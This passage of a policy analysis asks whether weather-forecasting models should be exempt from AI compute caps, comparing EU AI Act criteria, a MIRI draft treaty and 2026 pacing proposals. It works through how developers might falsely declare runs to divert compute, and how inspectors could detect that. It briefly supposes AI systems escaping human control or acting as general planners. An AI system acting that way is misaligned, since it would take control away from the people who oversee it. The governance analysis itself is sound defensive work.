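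The guidelines give the example of a model "trained specifically for modelling weather patterns or physical systems" with 10^24 FLOP. That is ten times the threshold, but the European Commission concludes that the model is not general-purpose. If it can't generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video, it doesn't meet the criterion. If it also does only a narrow set of tasks well, that confirms that it is not general-purpose. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rules, mentions only the condition about output. The condition about tasks would matter for a model that generates no language but can do many different tasks.

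A model can also fall outside the general-purpose category because it does only a narrow range of tasks, even if it produces the kind of output the criterion covers. For example, a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion because it generates text, but the Commission wouldn't count it as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well.

This example only settles which legal duties apply, because the AI Act doesn't ban large training runs. If a company wrongly treats a general model as a weather model, regulators and the public don't get the required documents, and the company risks a fine. The Commission has had the power to impose such fines since August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Under a compute cap, the same mistake would allow a training run the cap is meant to stop, so a cap may need a stricter boundary than the AI Act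 does.

The boundary is also unsettled. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has already raised the threshold once, from the 10^22 FLOP proposed in the consultation draft, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. It did so after deciding that the smaller models among its reference examples were noncommercial research projects that the Act shouldn't cover. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) criticizes the guidelines for still leaving "significant generality" undefined.

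The phrase "physical systems" is too broad for an exemption from a compute cap, because it covers models of explosions as well as models of rain. That breadth hardly matters in a rule about who has to write documentation, but a cap exemption should name the atmosphere, the oceans and the land surface.

### Drawing the line by output

An authority could define weather models by what they produce. GraphCast outputs physical quantities, each with a place, a time and a unit. An inspector can confirm this from the code before training starts, so output is the easiest criterion to check.

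The European criterion is mainly of this type, but it lists the outputs that suggest a model is general, and models with only other outputs don't meet it. The European Commission gives a model that plays chess or video games as another example that doesn't meet it. By the same logic, a model that outputs commands to a power grid or orders to a stock exchange wouldn't meet it either. People who want a cap because they fear AI systems that act in the world would be safer with a list of permitted outputs, such as temperature, wind, rainfall and wave height.

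Images are hard to classify under either version, because a photograph and a weather map are both grids of numbers. The European criterion mentions only images made from text. But in another example, the Commission says that a model for increasing the resolution of images meets the criterion because it "can generate images", although that task needs no text. On this reading, WeatherNext 3 might meet the criterion if its training took enough compute, since it predicts future satellite images. It would then fall outside the rules only because its tasks are narrow. A cap could avoid this confusion by treating a predicted satellite image as a set of measurements, with each pixel giving the brightness of a known band of light over a known place.

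The more serious weakness is that regulators can infer little about what a model has learned from its output. Suppose a developer trained a network on ERA5 and most of the internet, then had it output only temperatures. The network would pass the test even though most of its knowledge had nothing to do with the weather. Adding other outputs later might take little work, just as small decoders were enough to adapt Aurora to hydrology.

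### Drawing the line by task

Defining the class by what a model can do comes closest to what supporters of caps care about, and it matches the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model. But it is hard to decide how many tasks a model performs. Aurora forecasts weather, waves, air pollution and cyclone tracks, which could count as four tasks or as one. GraphCast predicts hundreds of variables, but nobody would say it performs hundreds of tasks.

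*A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring generality by scoring a model in several cognitive domains, including comprehension, abstraction and logical reasoning, and combining the scores into a single number. This might work well for chatbots, but if the test questions are in words, GraphCast can't process them and would score zero. A model of the world economy that takes in and puts out only numbers would also score zero, so the test couldn't distinguish between the two.

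Testing also requires a model that is at least partly trained, while a cap has to be applied before training. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this for the runs it monitors, by letting the treaty's technical authority request copies of a model during training and pause the run if its abilities look worrying. An authority could do the same with a large weather model. But by then the developer would have spent part of its budget, and a half-trained model may not show every ability of the finished one.

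### Drawing the line by declared purpose

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would base exemptions mostly on an activity's purpose. It names some activities, such as self-driving cars, and would let the authority exempt "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General", who heads the authority. The United States and China could each veto an exemption. Developers working on an exempt activity could train models above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or the authority could presume approval for their runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

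A developer's assurance that a model is for weather forecasting would not be enough to exempt it. The draft treats any unauthorized development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This presumption would apply to a weather service that trained a forecasting model above the banned compute level without permission, even if the model's real purpose were obvious.

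This approach has the advantage that a model's purpose is known before training. The authority can also consider who is applying and attach conditions. But a model trained for a good purpose can still have general capabilities. A weather service might sincerely want a very large language model only to write storm warnings, and the result could be as general as any other language model of that size.

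It is also hard to say which developers should qualify. An exemption limited to weather services would have excluded GraphCast, Aurora and the other best-known models, which came from technology companies. Including technology companies would open the exemption to some of the developers that a cap is mainly meant to restrain. The vetoes add a political problem, since China could block a model from Google and the United States could block one from Huawei.

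An authority could make weather declarations stricter by rejecting any that mention "other applications" without listing them. This would follow the approach of EU law on high-risk AI systems, which takes a system's intended purpose from the provider's own instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Mayer Brown describes draft guidance under which a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable, without ruling out high-risk uses, is taken to intend those uses as well.

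### The same hard cases under each criterion

The table below applies a simple version of each criterion. The output criterion, which is the European one, exempts a model unless it generates language, or generates images or video from text. The task criterion exempts a model if forecasting the physical environment is the only thing it can do competently. The purpose criterion exempts a model if the authority accepts that its developer is training it to forecast the weather or its effects. The last four rows describe types of model, not particular systems.

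| Model | Output | Tasks | Declared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Aurora, adapted to waves and pollution | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, if the purpose covers oceans and air quality |
| WeatherNext 3 itself | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Gemini, which gives users WeatherNext 3 forecasts | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Weather model that also reads and writes text bulletins | Not exempt | Exempt, if it can write about nothing else | Exempt |
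| General video model that forecasts radar images | Exempt, unless it works from text | Not exempt | Depends on who trains it and why |
| Language model fine-tuned to forecast | Not exempt | Not exempt, unless it has lost its other abilities | Fine-tuning exempt, original training not |
| Earth model that includes economic activity | Exempt, if it outputs only numbers | Probably not exempt | Exempt, if presented as forecasting the weather's effects |

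All three criteria exempt today's forecasting models. Aurora also forecasts waves and air pollution, so the definition must extend slightly beyond weather to cover it, but these are physical systems, so Aurora fits the European example too. The criteria lead to different results only when a model combines forecasting with something else.

A compute cap applies to training, so the exemption should cover a training run rather than a product. Google, for example, delivers WeatherNext 3's forecasts through Gemini. If Gemini only looks up finished forecasts, WeatherNext 3 could still qualify for the exemption, but Gemini would not. The European Commission similarly applies the rules for general-purpose models even when a model is part of a larger system.

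The answer would change if Google trained the two together, so that one process adjusted the parameters of both. They would then be parts of a single model that generates language. An inspector could check for this in the training code, which determines which parameters change.

The European criterion relies on output, so it would deny an exemption to a weather model that writes "heavy rain after noon" but exempt an economic model that predicts how companies and households respond to a shortage. That is backwards for a cap meant to prevent loss of control, because knowledge of how people react could make a broad Earth model useful to a general planner. A criterion based on declared purpose could exempt both models. The task criterion could classify both correctly, but only after they had been trained.

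For the video model, the training data matters most. Ordinary video shows people, machines and the consequences of actions, and robotics developers have already turned video predictors into controllers. A model trained on such video would pass the output test if it continued a sequence of frames without a text prompt. A network trained only on radar images could have the same design and type of output, but it would be an ordinary weather model.

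The fine-tuned language model is an easier case. Fine-tuning it on weather data usually adds a skill without removing the others, so it remains a language model. The European Commission has a rule for such changes, but it determines who counts as the model's provider, not what kind of model it is. Whoever modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a third is about 1.7 × 10^24. That is 17 times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training, so any fine-tuning the draft allows would fall far below the Commission's threshold.

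*A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, a report on the AI Act, also considers comparing a model's abilities or answers before and after the change. That would suit a weather exemption better, because the authority needs to know whether the model can still do other things. Even a model that had lost its other abilities might regain them with a little more training. The superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar propose would address this by covering systems that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level. The simplest rule would exclude all fine-tuned language models from the exemption.

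### Whether excluding language would be enough

A simple rule would exempt a weather model only if it had no language ability. The Commission's reasons for singling out language support this rule, and so does the fact that text contains many accounts of people's plans and how they turned out. The rule would also be easy to check, because an inspector could look for text in both the training data and the output.

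Requiring that exempt models contain no language wouldn't be enough by itself. An economic model can consist entirely of numbers, and a video model can learn about human behavior without any text. Scher and colleagues want their treaty's definition of AI to cover more than language models because they think superintelligence might come from a different kind of system. An exemption for every model without language could cover such a system.

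The rule would also forbid some useful products if developers built them as single large models, such as a forecasting model that writes flood warnings in dozens of languages and reads them aloud to people who can't read, or one that answers a farmer's questions about when to sow. Developers also couldn't train a weather model directly on ships' logs, written storm reports or the notes in which forecasters explain their reasoning.

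Most of these products don't need a single model. An exempt weather model can produce the numbers, and a separate language model can put them into words. The Zephyrus agent already divides the work this way, and the MIRI draft would leave existing language models available. A new bulletin writer could also be very small. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each word or piece of a word. A model with 100 million parameters that learned from a billion such pieces would need

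6 × 10^8 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^17 FLOP,

or about 1/17,000 of the draft's monitored threshold. It would need no exemption. For a routine bulletin, a fixed template with blanks for the numbers might do.

Learning from written records is harder to replace. Someone could first convert a storm report into a date, a place and a depth of water, by hand or with an existing language model. This would lose some detail, but probably not much forecasting accuracy. Airport weather reports are lines of letters and digits, but they would cause no difficulty because ordinary software can convert them into numbers before they reach the weather model.

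An authority could instead permit language within limits. A draft US bill from Senator Blackburn's office excludes from its definition of a chatbot any service that gives only contextual replies and can't respond on topics outside "a narrow specified purpose". Testers can check a finished product against a rule like this by asking it about other subjects, but the rule is less useful for approving a training run, because there is no trained model to test yet. The authority would have to restrict the training text, perhaps to weather bulletins alone, and expect that a model trained only on that text could say little about other subjects.

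### A definition that could work

The most promising definition combines output and purpose with a rule about training data. The model would output only listed physical quantities that describe the atmosphere, oceans, land or ice. It would train only on measurements and simulations of the same things, which rules out text, ordinary video and records of what people and companies do. The developer would declare a forecasting purpose and list every input, so the authority could see whether users could enter human actions, such as spraying reflective particles.

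Scher and colleagues would already require developers to give the authority access to all training code and data for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Extending that requirement to larger weather runs would let inspectors check every part of this definition except the purpose.

GraphCast and WeatherNext 3 fit the definition. Aurora fits too, as long as the data rule excludes records of human activity but not its physical traces, such as pollution from rush-hour traffic. The bulletin writer, the general video model, the fine-tuned language model and the economic model fall outside it. Their developers could still apply to the authority for individual permission.

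This definition would exclude some harmless models, but that matters little if developers can get the same products by connecting an exempt model to a separate one. It would also need occasional revision, such as when forecasters wanted to add wildfire smoke or crop growth, and each addition would bring the class closer to human activity. The fifth premise is therefore sound for a narrow class of physical forecasting models, provided inspectors can see the code and the data, but not for "models of the Earth" in general, because that phrase covers both GraphCast and a simulation of the world's human population.

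## Whether a weather exemption would hold over time

The sixth premise of the argument for an exemption is that it would continue to cover only what its drafters intended. Even a well-drafted exemption could fail later. Someone might falsely declare a training run as weather forecasting, officials might gradually widen the definition of a weather model, or other industries might use the exemption to win their own. How serious these threats are depends largely on procedure, and MIRI's draft treaty sets out a detailed one.

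### How the MIRI draft would grant an exemption

Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets a technical body authorize exemptions from the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The article's examples don't include weather, so forecasters would have to rely on the clause for other activities that the body's director-general deems safe. The executive council that oversees the body would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and either could veto the decision.

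An exemption could let a developer exceed 10^24 FLOP under the body's oversight, but the draft doesn't say in detail what that oversight involves. The closest guide is the procedure for monitored runs, which on a literal reading applies to every permitted run above 10^22 FLOP:

1. Before training starts, the developer's government reports the run and supplies all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the FLOP. The body's staff examine the data under supervision, and a log records their access. The body can reject the run if it doesn't get enough access.
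2. Inspectors representing the United States and China go to the facility and check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors must approve in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes.
3. During training, the developer may make small changes that the body approved in advance, and must report them.
4. The body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and the finished one. If it sees worrying abilities, it can pause the run or a whole class of runs.

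This would be awkward for forecasters. ECMWF would need permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector, although no European country would have a seat on the council at first. A US national laboratory would have to let Chinese inspectors into its computing facility.

The list of permitted techniques might hold forecasters back more than the compute limit does. MIRI explains that monitored runs could use algorithms from before the agreement, while inspectors would treat a newer one as a sign of forbidden research. GenCast's diffusion method is old enough to qualify. But weather models have improved largely through new designs, and each one would have to be added to the list before anyone could use it in a large run.

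Other burdens would remain even if the exemption lifted all of these. Article V of the draft would still require chip clusters above the 16-H100 limit to be in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Article II gives "every supercomputer" as an example of such a cluster. Each country would also have to update its register of clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.

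Under Article V, countries should also avoid keeping AI chips alongside other computers, but a weather center may want both in one place so it can run physics-based and AI forecasts together. Scher and colleagues concede that the benefits of this separation may not justify the difficulty.

The rules on chips would also protect the exemption from abuse. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take the same chips 20 years, so in practice it would require a larger cluster, which inspectors should already know about.

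### Falsely declared runs

Suppose a developer gets an exemption for a weather run of 10^25 FLOP and uses a tenth of it to train on language data. That tenth is

0.1 × 10^25 = 10^24 FLOP,

which equals the most that the MIRI draft allows for an entire run without an exemption. It would be enough to train a language model with 50 billion parameters on about 3.3 trillion words or pieces of words. The other nine-tenths of the run could still produce a perfectly good weather model.

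*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes two ways to cheat on almost any rule that slows AI development. A company can mislead auditors about how it uses the chips they know about, or it can use chips they don't know about. A weather exemption doesn't affect cheating with hidden chips, but it makes the known ones harder to police. Under a flat ban, a run of 10^25 FLOP is illegal whatever it trains on, so an inspector only has to count operations. An exemption means the inspector also has to find out what the operations were for.

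Scher and colleagues like numerical limits partly because numbers prevent disputes over wording. Their example is the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That treaty left out explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, even though a country could learn much the same things from one as from a weapons test. In 1976 the two governments signed a second treaty that kept peaceful explosions as a separate category but applied the 150-kiloton limit to individual ones, which removed most of the reason to abuse the category.

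Inspectors of a weather run would have one advantage, because language data look nothing like maps of temperature and pressure. If a share p of the training data is not weather data, the chance that n randomly chosen examples all look innocent is

(1 − p)^n.

If a fraction p of the training data is language, inspectors need to check about 3/p randomly chosen examples for a 95% chance of finding at least one language example. They can manage both the 30 examples needed if the share is a tenth and the roughly 3,000 needed if it is only 0.1%, which comes to 10^22 FLOP in a run of 10^25.

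The calculation depends on the inspectors seeing the same data the model is trained on, and on the developer running the code it showed them. The inspectors would therefore need to check during training as well as before. The draft's right to copies of the unfinished model helps with this. Its protections for whistleblowers also help, since a run of this size involves many people.

Penalties would deter some developers. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who try to get around their bill's bans, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. But Larsen and Dean warn that when a limit depends on how work is labeled, companies can mislabel it without intending to deceive. For example, a team that wants to add shipping records to a weather model may sincerely believe it is still doing weather research.

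### How the definition could widen

Most extensions of a weather model would be sensible. Bodnar and colleagues already hope to apply Aurora's approach to floods, wildfires and crop yields. A crop model works better with records of what farmers planted. A utility would like the same model to forecast electricity demand in a heat wave, which requires records of how much electricity people used and what they paid. The model would then be learning about human behavior, even though each request was a modest addition to what the authority had already approved.

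The MIRI draft could make such extensions hard to reverse. Either council member can block a new exemption, and apparently either can also block the technical body from withdrawing it later. If American companies benefited from a loose definition of weather models, the United States could veto a tighter one. The director-general can lower compute thresholds alone in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

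One remedy is to give the exemption an expiry date. The council takes positive decisions only by consensus, so if the exemption needed a new vote every three years, either country could block its renewal if it lost confidence in the arrangement. But a laboratory might hesitate to buy a supercomputer for weather models if its permission could lapse soon after the machine arrived. The council could reduce this problem by allowing runs it had already approved to finish.

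Forbidding records of human activity entirely, instead of limiting their share, would also help. If the rule allowed 5%, somebody would soon have a good reason to ask for 6%, and neither number has any special justification. A limit of zero is easier to defend, although it would exclude some useful crop and energy models from the exemption.

### Pressure from other industries

The MIRI draft already suggests exempting self-driving cars and medical technology from the cap, so a weather exemption would not be the first. Both look riskier than weather forecasting in some respects. A self-driving system learns from recordings of people and has to choose actions. Medical technology could include biological models, for which the former US executive order set an unusually strict threshold.

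How easily other industries could use a weather exemption as a precedent depends on the official reason for it. If the reason is that forecasts save lives, the developer of a general chatbot that gives medical advice can make the same claim. If the reason is that the model learns only from physical measurements and simulations and outputs only physical quantities, far fewer developers can make it. Companies that map underground rock with sound waves would have a fair case, but robotics companies and banks would not. Legislators will probably find the lives saved more persuasive, but the narrower reason would be safer to write into the law.

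The number of exemptions matters even if each is well justified. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each exempt industry has a 2% chance per year of containing a large, falsely declared run that nobody stops. With one exempt industry, the chance of at least one such run in ten years is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%.

With ten exempt industries, it is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

People who want a cap only to slow the industry might accept either figure. MIRI thinks a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so it has reason to resist even an exemption that looks harmless if more exemptions are likely to follow.

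Refusing an exemption has political risks too. A cap that blocked a better hurricane model would give its opponents a strong example of overreach. Weather services, farmers and insurers might then join AI companies in campaigning against the cap. A narrow exemption could remove that grievance and help keep the cap in place. No country has a cap of this kind, so we can only guess which effect would be stronger.

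It would be better to settle the exemption's wording before a crisis. Leicht argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows yet what slowing AI development would mean in practice, and that policymakers will turn to a flawed mechanism if nobody develops a good one in time. Likewise, a legislature that wrote an exemption in the weeks after a deadly hurricane would probably write it too broadly.

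### Four possible designs

The table compares four designs. A blanket exemption lets any weather model exceed the cap without review. A separate ceiling gives weather models their own limit, such as 10^25 FLOP.

| Design | False declaration | Gradual widening | Pressure from other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Calling a run weather training gains nothing | There is no category to widen | Weather services may join the campaign against the cap |
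| Blanket exemption | A false label allows unlimited compute | Developers decide what counts as weather | Other industries have a simple precedent to copy |
| Separate ceiling | A false label allows a limited amount of extra compute | The category can widen, but the models can't exceed the ceiling | Other industries ask for ceilings of their own |
| License for each run | The authority can check the plan, code and data first | Depends on officials, who may feel bound by past approvals | Other industries lobby the licensing office |

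A blanket exemption is the weakest design against all three threats. It may be good enough for the EU, where a model's classification determines legal duties, but it is a poor fit for a ban. Having no exemption is the simplest option and hardly limits forecasters as long as nobody has a good reason to train a weather model above 10^24 FLOP, but it becomes harder to defend once somebody does.

How high a separate ceiling could safely be depends on how well inspectors can check the runs:

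ceiling = largest diversion the regulator will tolerate ÷ share of a run that could escape notice.

If the regulator can tolerate a diversion of 10^24 FLOP and inspectors could miss a tenth of a run, the ceiling can be 10^25 FLOP. A stricter regulator might tolerate only 10^22, the level at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval. If inspectors could miss 1% of a run, the ceiling would then be 10^24, which is no higher than the existing ban's threshold. Inspectors would have to reduce that share to 0.1% to justify a ceiling of 10^25.

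The formula applies to each run separately. If a developer could continue training the same model in a second exempt run, the diverted compute would add up. The ceiling should therefore apply to all of a model's training runs combined.

A license with a ceiling would be more stable than either alone. The license lets officials reject a model that has become too different from a weather model, and the ceiling limits the damage if they make a mistake. The MIRI draft comes close to a licensing system because inspectors approve individual runs, but it sets no upper limit for exempt runs.

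### A test of need

An authority could also ask whether a weather model needs the compute its developer requests. When Subramanian and colleagues trained a model on ERA5 with 2.25 × 10^21 FLOP, it already improved less than they had projected. A request for 10^25 FLOP to train a similar model on the same records would be about 4,400 times as large. The developer might be too optimistic rather than dishonest, but the authority should ask what the extra compute was for.

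The developer could answer by training smaller versions first. Suppose two developers want to use 10^25 FLOP and submit these invented results, where 100 is the forecast error of the smallest version:

| Training compute | Developer A's error | Developer B's error |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 100 | 100 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 90 | 95 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 81 | 94 |

Developer A's error falls by 10% each time compute rises tenfold. If this continues, the error will be about 66 at 10^25 FLOP, a large improvement. Developer B's progress has almost stopped, so there is little reason to expect much from another hundredfold increase in compute. The three small runs together use about 1% of the compute that each developer has requested.

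A developer could cheat by training the smallest version badly to make the larger ones look better. But the authority could repeat that run itself. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would perform 10^21 FLOP in less than 18 hours.

An obvious objection to a test of need is that new data could change how much compute is useful. MIRI makes a similar point about AI in general when it notes that scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality. MIRI's list of approved techniques would slow changes in algorithms, but weather data would keep changing as agencies launched satellites and ran more detailed simulations. A model trained on such data might keep improving far beyond the point where gains slowed for Subramanian and colleagues' model.

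New data can justify using more compute, which is a good reason not to write a fixed level of useful compute into law. It is a weaker objection to testing, because a developer can use the new data in the small test runs. A developer can test other good reasons to use more compute, such as a finer grid or a larger ensemble, in the same way.

A more difficult problem is that small runs may not show what a very large model could do. If the authority demanded proof of a gain in advance, it would block the runs that could provide it. As a compromise, the authority could let each new run use up to ten times as much compute as the largest one that had shown a clear gain. Starting from 2.25 × 10^21 FLOP, developers could reach 10^25 in four steps. At one step a year, a valuable model might arrive several years late, but the authority would see the results of each run before allowing a larger one.

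The test would not catch a dishonest developer who asked for a plausible amount of compute. It only limits how much such a developer could divert, so the authority would still have to inspect the data.

### Weather training in the 2026 pacing debate

Several of the 2026 proposals to "pace" AI development would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. They therefore have to define which work counts toward that limit, including whether work on weather models does.

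Larsen and Dean count all compute that has any positive effect on AI capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Their main examples are experiments with algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable AIs, and using AI inside the company for any of this. They admit there are many edge cases.

Training an ordinary weather model probably wouldn't count under this definition, unless "more capable" includes being better at forecasting. It could count if the team developed a training method that also improved language models, which could well happen because many weather models are transformers, like the models behind chatbots. An exemption could therefore advance general-purpose AI even if nobody misused the weather model.

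In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that still works when companies relabel their work to avoid it, and that experts can apply without much disagreement. They point out that counting everything an AI company does would meet these requirements, but they prefer to exclude some work, partly so that companies can spend their remaining compute on safety. The excluded categories include "narrow product development", where a weather model would most naturally belong.

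That would give weather training a kind of exemption, but it might not last. Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the category if it proves hard to judge, and weather training would then count as capabilities work. They would rather include harmless work by mistake than leave out work that speeds up AI.

This preference would hurt forecasters much less under a limit on a company's total compute than under a cap on each run. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform about 1.2 × 10^28 operations in a year. Under Larsen and Dean's 15% limit, it could spend about 1.9 × 10^27 of them on capabilities. A weather run of 10^25 FLOP would use about half a percent of that allowance. The company might object to giving up that share, but it could still train the model, whereas MIRI's cap would forbid it.

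Some other pacing rules would leave less room for weather models. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as one option, that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to serving customers and 25% to safety work that they publish. Everything else, including weather models, would have to fit into the remaining 5%. Their simplest option, a temporary pause, could require companies to use all their compute to serve customers, which would stop weather training at those companies.

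A deployment lag would allow companies to use only older models for AI research. It would not restrict what they train, so weather training would be unaffected. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare this rule with limits on research compute. They think compute limits are about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

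These proposals are aimed at AI companies, so they would affect Google DeepMind's forecasting team but probably not ECMWF.

The pacing proposals also suggest ways to police a weather exemption. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish a disclosure perhaps every two weeks, describing about 30 projects that supposedly don't advance capabilities. The projects would be a random sample, weighted by compute, and an auditor would verify the disclosure.

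If a project falsely labeled as a weather project used 10% of the compute in this category, it would have about a 96% chance of appearing in a given disclosure. A project using 1% would have only a 26% chance, but an 84% chance of appearing at least once in six disclosures, or about three months. Someone would still have to notice that the description was wrong for the project to be exposed.

Lifland and colleagues' rule for safety work could also help. It would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results, which makes it less attractive to use that compute for something else. Many weather developers already publish their code and models, so a similar condition on exempt runs would change little for them. It would be harder on companies that sell forecasts based on their own observations.

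### Reusing the weights after training

A weather exemption also has to address what happens to a model after training. Somebody could use the weights of an exempt model, which may have taken 10^25 FLOP to train, as the starting point for a different model.

As worded, the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training covers any model, but Scher and colleagues explain that they meant it for models that existed before the agreement. An exemption should therefore state which limit applies to exempt models. Even a limit of 10^23 FLOP would leave a developer a fair amount of room, because it is 1% of a 10^25 FLOP run and ten times the level at which monitoring begins.

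The risk that an exempt model will be retrained for another purpose is probably small if it was trained only on atmospheric data. Its weights contain nothing about language or people, so a developer who wanted a chatbot would need new compute for nearly all of the training. Starting from a language model that existed before the agreement would be much easier. The risk is greater for a broader Earth model that has also been trained on data about human behavior, since a little further training might be enough to turn it into a planner.

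An authority could test this before a developer released the weights. It could briefly train both the exempt model and a new network of the same design on text or another unrelated task. If the exempt model learned much faster, it had probably acquired something more general than knowledge of the weather. The developer would then have to keep the weights private or apply for a different kind of permission. The draft already lets the technical body request the finished model, so that body could run the test.

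The exemption could also end when a model stops being a weather model. Suppose a developer joins an exempt model trained with 10^25 FLOP to a small language model and trains the two together with another 10^22. This is a minor run if the authority counts only the new training, but if it counts all the compute used to train both parts, the combined model is far above the ban's threshold and needs its own approval. Counting all the compute would discourage developers from using a weather exemption to prepare a general model. It would also restrict harmless combinations, such as a forecasting model joined to a language model that writes bulletins, but their developers could keep the two models separate.

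None of these rules would work well once the weights were public, because anyone could then retrain the model with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the authority. The benefits of open release may justify this risk for a narrow weather model. To prevent the open release of a model that failed the test on unrelated tasks, the authority would have to refuse open release before training began or make the license conditional on passing.
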